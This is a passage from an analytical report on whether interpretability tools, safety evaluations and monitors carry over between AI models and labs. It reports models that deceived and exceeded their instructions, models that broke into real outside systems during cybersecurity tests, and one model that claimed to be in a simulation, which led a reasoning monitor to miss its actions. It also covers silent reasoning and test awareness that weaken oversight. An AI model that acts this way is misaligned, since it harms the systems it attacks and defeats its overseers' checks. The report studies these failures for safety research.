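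For each pair of models, Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to map one model's middle-layer activations to the other's. The first test used 20 new questions and measured how often the mapped activations for a question were closest to the receiving model's own activations for that question. In the second test, the receiving model was given only the prompt "Answer:". Cárdenas Piepereit replaced its activations at the end of this prompt with the mapped activations for a question, let it generate up to 25 tokens, and checked which of the 20 questions the text most resembled. Chance accuracy was 5% on each test.

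| Models | Success in matching states | Success after replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | Not tested |

Replacing the activations with the state for a wrong question never led Phi-3 to the right one, so the 23% is probably a real effect. But it is only seven successes in 30 trials, which repeated ten questions three times each.

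Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on architecture. This fits the result for FLAN-T5, but one model is weak evidence, especially since FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective. Broad architectural differences can't explain why Mistral failed the second test, because Mistral reads text in the same direction as Phi-3. Something more specific to Mistral must have mattered, perhaps the layer where the new state was inserted. So for the institute in the opening example, a transferred probe might detect lying in GPT even if a transferred steering direction did nothing to stop it.

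### SharedSAE: one dictionary for several models

Instead of translating one model's dictionary for another, researchers can train a common dictionary from the start. This also avoids having to match features between separately trained SAEs, which often disagree even when they come from the same model. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this for four models of about one billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Training works as follows:

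1. All four models read the same text. They split it into different tokens, so an alignment program finds short stretches that end at the same place for every model and records each model's activations there.
2. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list of feature strengths. The lists share one numbering, so that feature 500 is meant to be the same feature in every model.
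3. The system divides each list by its overall length, adds up the four lists and keeps the 128 features with the highest totals. In half of the training steps, one model chosen at random picks the features alone.
4. Each model also has its own decoder, which reconstructs that model's activations from the strengths of the chosen features. It has to do this from its own model's strengths and also from each of the other models' strengths, after rescaling them.

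The division in step 3 keeps the model with the largest activations from determining every choice of feature. For example, three features might have strengths of (30, 40, 0) in one model and (4, 0, 3) in another. Adding these gives (34, 40, 3), so the top feature is the second, which only the first model has. Dividing each vector by its Euclidean length, 50 for the first and 5 for the second, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). These add up to (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), so the top feature is now the first, which both models have.

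Training sometimes uses only one model's activations to select features from the dictionary, so researchers can later use the dictionary on a single model without running the other three. Used this way, *SharedSAE* explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations on average. SAEs trained separately for each model explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary retained 96.6% of their performance.

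Many labels also carried over between models. An automated test scored how well each label distinguished texts that activate a feature from other texts. Labels that scored at least 0.9 in one model averaged 0.85 when Ognev and colleagues tested them on all four. But only about 17% of the features had a label that scored that high in any model. High-scoring labels were also scarce for the separate SAEs, so the scarcity may be due more to the labelling procedure than to the sharing.

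A shared dictionary shows that researchers can translate between the models, but not that the models would have had the same features without it, because the training in step 4 rewards the encoders for giving each feature number the same meaning in every model. When features were selected for each model separately, an average of 59 of the 128 were the same across all four.

It also doesn't show that the models use a feature in the same way. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each feature reflected patterns in the input and how strongly it affected the output. The two scores had average correlations between models of only 0.52 and 0.48. Strengthening a feature generally pushed every model towards the same concept, but the models then used it in partly different ways. We would expect this if models encode a problem similarly but then process it differently.

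### Attaching a new model

Researchers can add a model to *SharedSAE* without changing the dictionary, which is its most useful property for later generations of a lineage. They train only an encoder and decoder for the new model, guided by the features that the original models select for each stretch of text, so all the existing labels stay in place.

| Model attached | How it differs from the models already there | Variance explained, relative to its own SAE |
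|---|---|---|
| Each of the original four, left out in turn | Different family | 98% on average |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Further training to follow instructions | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | Different company (Tencent) | 101% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Three in four layers use linear attention | 97% |

The result for Qwen3.5 is encouraging because none of the original models used linear attention, which takes less compute than ordinary attention. Training a new encoder and decoder was important, since the figure for Qwen3.5 was only 67% when Ognev and colleagues instead used a linear map into one of the original models' activations.

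All these models are much smaller than the latest Claude or GPT, and Ognev and colleagues used only English web text and read each model at about 85% of its depth. They also looked for features that earlier research had reported, representing 13 kinds of concept, including abstract ones. Most candidates failed, often because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept, and the researchers reported only six that passed. One of these represented a positive or negative evaluation in two languages. So the method can find some abstract features that all four models share, but nobody has shown that it would find a shared feature for deception in frontier models.

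Attaching a model also requires its activations, which outsiders can't get for Claude, GPT or Gemini. The model's developer would have to do the work itself or give an institute access. To attach GPT to a dictionary that came from Claude, OpenAI would also need a record of which features were active in Claude on a large amount of text. Anthropic might not want to give a competitor that much information about its model.

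### Tools that turn activations into text

A tool that describes activations in English might seem to avoid the problem of translation, because people can read its output whichever model it describes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced such a tool at Anthropic. One language model, the verbaliser V, writes a description of an activation h. A second, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

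‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so a description earns a reward if it helps R to find its way back to h.

The tool helped Anthropic check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. For example, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested the model had decided the user was a Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The tool also revealed cases in which Claude seemed to believe it was being tested without writing this down.

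The tool's output is English, but the tool is specific to one model. V and R both start as copies of the model they explain, so another company would have to train its own pair. Anthropic has released the training code and trained pairs for several open models, which makes the method easy to reuse.

The descriptions also contain many false statements, and these did not become less frequent during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that statements were also more reliable when they recurred at several points in a text. They recommend using the tool to suggest explanations that researchers then check by other means.

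In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, using its reconstructor to measure whether a true description fitted an activation better than an alternative did. The true description fitted better in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself that contained one false claim, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark". With 35 conversations, 60.2% is statistically compatible with the 50% expected by chance.

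Comparing angles helps explain the difference. The reconstructed activation already points about 22 degrees away from the real one. Adding one false claim increased this error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while switching to the description of another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. Training therefore strongly rewards the verbaliser for identifying the right conversation, but barely rewards it for getting every detail right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to recover an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

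In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) show that a verbaliser can be good at reconstruction even when most of its statements are inaccurate. They began one verbaliser's training with wholly implausible statements. After training, it was almost as good at reconstruction as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

Denamganaï cites an experiment in which one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model, with a moderate loss of accuracy. This is weaker evidence of similar internals than it seems, because much of each description summarized the text the model had just read, and any two models that read the same text could share that. To test whether the tool can reveal lying in a second model, researchers would need cases where the text alone doesn't show whether the model is lying.

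### What a redesigned successor would break

An AI system that designs its successor could change anything these tools depend on. A new architecture might have no counterpart to the layer that a probe reads, or might move information by a route that the tool doesn't cover. Natural language autoencoders read one activation at a time, and even in a Transformer, information can reach the output through attention without passing through that activation. A model that kept most of its working memory in a separate store could be even harder to inspect this way. Qwen3.5 shows that a tool can still work after some changes of architecture, but the model's designers were not trying to replace the Transformer altogether.

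A successor could also have features missing from the old dictionary, such as one for "another AI will check this work". A frozen dictionary might express this as a combination of "AI" and "checking", and someone reading the labels would see nothing unusual. The feature could also fall into the roughly 20% of variance that *SharedSAE* leaves unexplained even in the models it started with. If the feature were rare, the average score would hardly reveal the problem, because such averages give little weight to rare tokens, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers would have to look for specific texts where reconstruction had become worse, or train a new dictionary and compare it with the old one.

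The loss of readable reasoning might matter most. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone who can see this text can check it for signs of bad intentions. This is the easiest way of inspecting a model's reasoning to reuse, because it needs no activations and no map between models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called it a promising but fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. If a lineage reasoned in activations or in a shorthand of its own, people could no longer check its reasoning by reading it.

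Two lineages show early signs of doing more of their reasoning silently. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. If both companies' models do more of their reasoning silently, the lineages will become more alike in a way that makes them harder to inspect, and overseers will depend more on interpretability tools that they have to rebuild for each model.

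On December 3, 2026, Lindsey gave this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, including monitors that read activations. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). A complete map of one model's circuits would take years and might not apply to its successor, so both teams' new approach suits a period when models change quickly.

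Lindsey says that as models write out less of their reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that read activations directly. Some tools do this by turning activations into text, but some of that text is false, so researchers need other evidence to confirm it. Anthropic's researchers can look for that evidence in Claude's training data, as they did with the answers in Russian. An outside institute that rebuilt the tools for another company's model would usually have less evidence to check the text against.

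## Reusing safety evaluations across labs

Most safety evaluations examine a model's behaviour, so they need much less access than a probe or a feature dictionary. An evaluator gives the model a task, such as a request for help with a weapon or an opportunity to cheat, and scores what it does. Another laboratory could reuse either the test or its result. OpenAI can run Anthropic's test for deception on GPT even if GPT and Claude work completely differently. But Claude's passing the test is evidence about GPT only if the two models share whatever made Claude pass.

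### Running one company's tests on another's models

Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's public models in 2025. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the scenarios covered misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, meaning strongly inclined to act against its developer's intentions. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while the company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

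Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1, according to VentureBeat. This was true of both companies' models, so in this respect o3 was more like Claude 4 than like GPT-4.1. However, o4-mini resisted jailbreaks but was still among the models that cooperated with misuse. The companies could therefore reuse each other's tests, but o3's results would have been a poor guide even to other OpenAI models.

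Outside evaluators can apply one assessment to several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies also base tests on each other's accidents. After OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Anthropic built a test based partly on that attack and ran it on Claude.

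A test may still need changes before it works on a new model. Two models could share a dangerous tendency but show it in response to different wording, or only with certain tools. A model might also behave well because it recognises the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this as a limitation and notes that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. If lineages diverge, evaluators will have to adapt their prompts more, but they can keep the scenario and the definition of failure.

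### The argument for reusing a result

A company that wants to rely on another model's result needs an argument like this:

1. Tests found model A safe.
2. The tests would have revealed a serious problem if A had one.
3. Model B resembles A in every respect that matters for safety.
4. Therefore, B is safe.

Real models never resemble each other perfectly, so we need to know how much a partial resemblance is worth. Take a dangerous flaw that a share q of comparable models have, and let r be the correlation between A having it and B having it. Then

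P(B has the flaw, given that A doesn't) = q(1 − r)

P(B has the flaw, given that A does) = q + r(1 − q)

Suppose 10% of models have the flaw, and the correlation between A having it and B having it is 0.5. If A doesn't have the flaw, the chance that B has it falls from 10% to 5%. If A does have it, the chance rises to 55%. For a clean result on A to lower B's risk to 1%, the correlation would have to be 0.9. So when a flaw is uncommon and the correlation is moderate, finding the flaw in A is a strong reason to worry about B, but not finding it is only slightly reassuring.

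The calculation assumes we know for certain whether A has the flaw. In practice, the first two premises are also open to doubt.

### How reliable is the original result?

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

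The review was relatively brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so it was not an independent test of the models. It still shows why a company can't simply reuse a finding of low risk for another model. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the finding doesn't apply to a successor or a rival's model that can do more. Self-improvement is meant to produce more capable successors, so such findings may expire quickly in a self-improving lineage.

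Anthropic already reuses some conclusions within its own lineage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic uses experience with earlier Claude models as one of four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have escaped notice. It acknowledges that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would weaken this argument.

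### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the new model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

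OpenAI developed both models and gave them nearly the same name, but only the first met its standard for release. The second was supposed to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). This improvement might have contributed to the problem, since a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions.

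OpenAI keeps both models' weights private, so outsiders can't tell how much their internals differ. The difference might be small, since rewarding slightly different behaviour in training could make a model more willing to deceive while leaving most of its representations unchanged. The two models could then have a very high CKA and share most nearest neighbours. Supporting the third premise therefore requires evidence about the particular mechanisms that make a model safe or unsafe, not just a high overall similarity score. Researchers don't yet know how to identify all of these mechanisms.

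OpenAI found the problem because it tested the new version instead of relying on the old result. If a result can fail to carry over between two versions planned about a month apart, another company would need very good evidence before relying on that result for its own model.

### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

European regulators have a formal version of this argument. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for AI companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must make the case separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

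The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report, or it was already on the market before the Code came out.
- The company has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, among other characteristics.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

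The company must then compare the new model with the reference:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

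A company that meets these conditions can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code otherwise requires for that risk, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. It still has to justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

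The option for older models is the weakest part of the rule. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's full assessment, so the second premise may have little support. The limit on benchmark scores is a stronger protection because it rules out most new frontier models, which companies build to be more capable than their predecessors. The rule should mainly help companies that release smaller models or minor updates.

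Similar internals are neither required nor enough for a model to qualify. The Code mentions architecture but not representations or mechanisms, so a model that works differently can qualify if the company has no reason to think the difference raises the risk. A web edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, leaves architecture out of the list of differences to consider when comparing the models.

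### What a different company could show

Suppose xAI wanted to use Claude as the reference for a new Grok model. It could run the same benchmarks on both models, but it would also need sufficient visibility into Claude. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have this visibility if it built the reference model itself or has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment, "including the model parameters". Anthropic doesn't give competitors Claude's parameters, so xAI would have to establish its visibility in some other way and allow a wide safety margin for what it didn't know.

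Without the visibility condition, a company that knew little about a model would find the comparison easier to pass, because it would know of few ways the models differ.

A model with freely downloadable weights would make a better reference, because another company could examine its activations and run any test on it. That company might still lack information about the training data or the developer's unpublished test results.

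An independent evaluator with access to both companies' models could compare them without revealing either company's secrets to the other. But the Code's condition concerns what the company itself can see, so a confidential comparison might not satisfy it. Publishing the details could also be difficult, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment of its research showed. A convincing comparison would probably need details of architecture and training, which could help competitors.

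The Code sets a lower bar for applying evidence of risk from one model to another than for applying evidence of safety. It defines a "similar model" as one that a company assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities and tendencies. When companies identify risks, they must consider information about similar models, including serious incidents. An incident at one company can therefore give another a reason to review its own safety framework, even if it has never examined the internals of the first company's model. The correlation example supports this difference in treatment, since A's flaw was much stronger evidence about B than A's clean result was.

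The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not listed.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems during tests by their developers or other evaluators. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model did so during internal cybersecurity testing, and that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed its models entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed the same about its own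 models.

Anthropic has published the most detailed analysis. In four incidents, it gave Claude models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic analysed three of the four incidents in depth.

| Model | What it did | What it wrote in its reasoning | How it responded to different evidence |
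|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | It was in a simulation | Stopped only when the evidence of a real network was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Broke into other organisations' accounts | It was on a replica of the whole internet | Stopped after realising the network was real, but continued in most reruns |
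| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise | Attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised it |

All three models attacked real systems, but their written reasoning differed, and so did their reactions when researchers changed the evidence. This suggests that even models from one lineage can reach the same harmful behaviour by different routes. It doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ, because a model's written reasoning may not describe what caused its actions. Interpretability evidence weakly suggested that some of Mythos 5's statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic describes two broad problems across the incidents: recklessness, and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

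Nobody has published a matching comparison between companies. Similar internals could explain why Claude, GPT and other models behaved alike, but so could similar tests. The same outside partner, identified as Irregular in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), built the exercises in all four Anthropic incidents. Training could also explain the similarity, since a model trained to keep working on difficult tasks may take any available route to a solution, whatever its internal mechanism.

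Differences in behaviour are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The same weights therefore produced acceptable behaviour in most runs and harmful behaviour in others. Two companies' models would have to differ consistently over many runs before we could infer anything about their internals from the difference.

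A better comparison would put every company's model in the same scenario and change one piece of evidence at a time. Anthropic has done something similar with its own models, using a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such an action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network.

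These incidents also cast doubt on the premise that tests would reveal a serious problem. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. If every company's tests had the same gap, passing all of them would have provided little more assurance than passing one company's.

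### Shared blind spots

Checks are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two laboratories each have an AI model that checks other models for danger, and each misses 10% of unsafe models. If p is the chance that one check misses and r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If the checks are independent, they both miss 0.1² = 1% of unsafe models. If the correlation is 0.5, they both miss

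0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055

or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 unsafe models, 55 would get past both checks instead of ten.

Adding more checks may not help much. Suppose each check misses 10% of unsafe models. Half of the time, all the checks succeed or fail together because they share a blind spot, and the other half they are independent, so any two checks have a correlation of 0.5. Three checks would then all miss 5.05% of unsafe models, and adding more checks could not reduce this below 5%. Three independent checks would all miss only 0.1%.

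Researchers have measured correlated mistakes on ordinary questions. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy with the score

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what we would see if the models' mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is about 0.42. (The full version of the score uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

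Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that a model acting as a judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were like its own. A company that uses its own model to evaluate the next generation might therefore get scores that are too high, even without deliberate favoritism by the judge.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or architecture, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

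These studies mostly concern wrong answers, and the correlation for missed safety problems could be higher or lower. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions. For example, if an answer key is wrong, two good models that give the correct answer will both be marked wrong. Two models can also make the same mistake for different internal reasons, so correlated errors are not direct evidence that their mechanisms have converged. Still, a safety check can fail on both models at once even if their internals differ.

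The Mythos 5 incident shows how a monitor can fail. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and reckless behaviour after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They caught the others but missed this one because Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, which led them to treat its actions as harmless. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

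A monitor from the same lineage as the model it watches may accept the same false arguments. A monitor from another company could be more independent, though copying and common training data may have given it some of the same weaknesses. Companies could choose monitors partly by how rarely they miss the same known failures, even if one of them is slightly less accurate alone. For example, two independent checks that each miss 15% of unsafe models would both miss only 2.25%, compared with 5.5% for the correlated pair above.

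Convergence could also help companies repair flaws, because a fix that works on one model is more likely to work on another. But an attack that disables one model's safeguards may also work on the others before their developers can respond. Divergence makes a single failure less likely to spread, but it leaves developers with more separate flaws to find and fix. The table compares the consequences of convergence and divergence in the mechanisms that affect safety.

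| | Convergence | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | One company's tests need little adaptation for another's models, but a gap in the tests can affect everyone | Companies can share scenarios and scoring rules, but have to adapt prompts and tools to each model |
| Results | A clean result is some evidence about other models, and a flaw is a strong reason to check them | A result for one model reveals little about another, so each needs its own full assessment |
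| Monitoring by other models | A monitor is more likely to miss the same problems as the model it watches | A monitor from another lineage is more likely to notice those problems, but may misread unfamiliar reasoning |
| Spread of a common flaw | One flaw or attack can affect many companies' models, and one repair may help many of them | Flaws are more likely to stay within one lineage, but developers have more kinds of flaw to find and repair |
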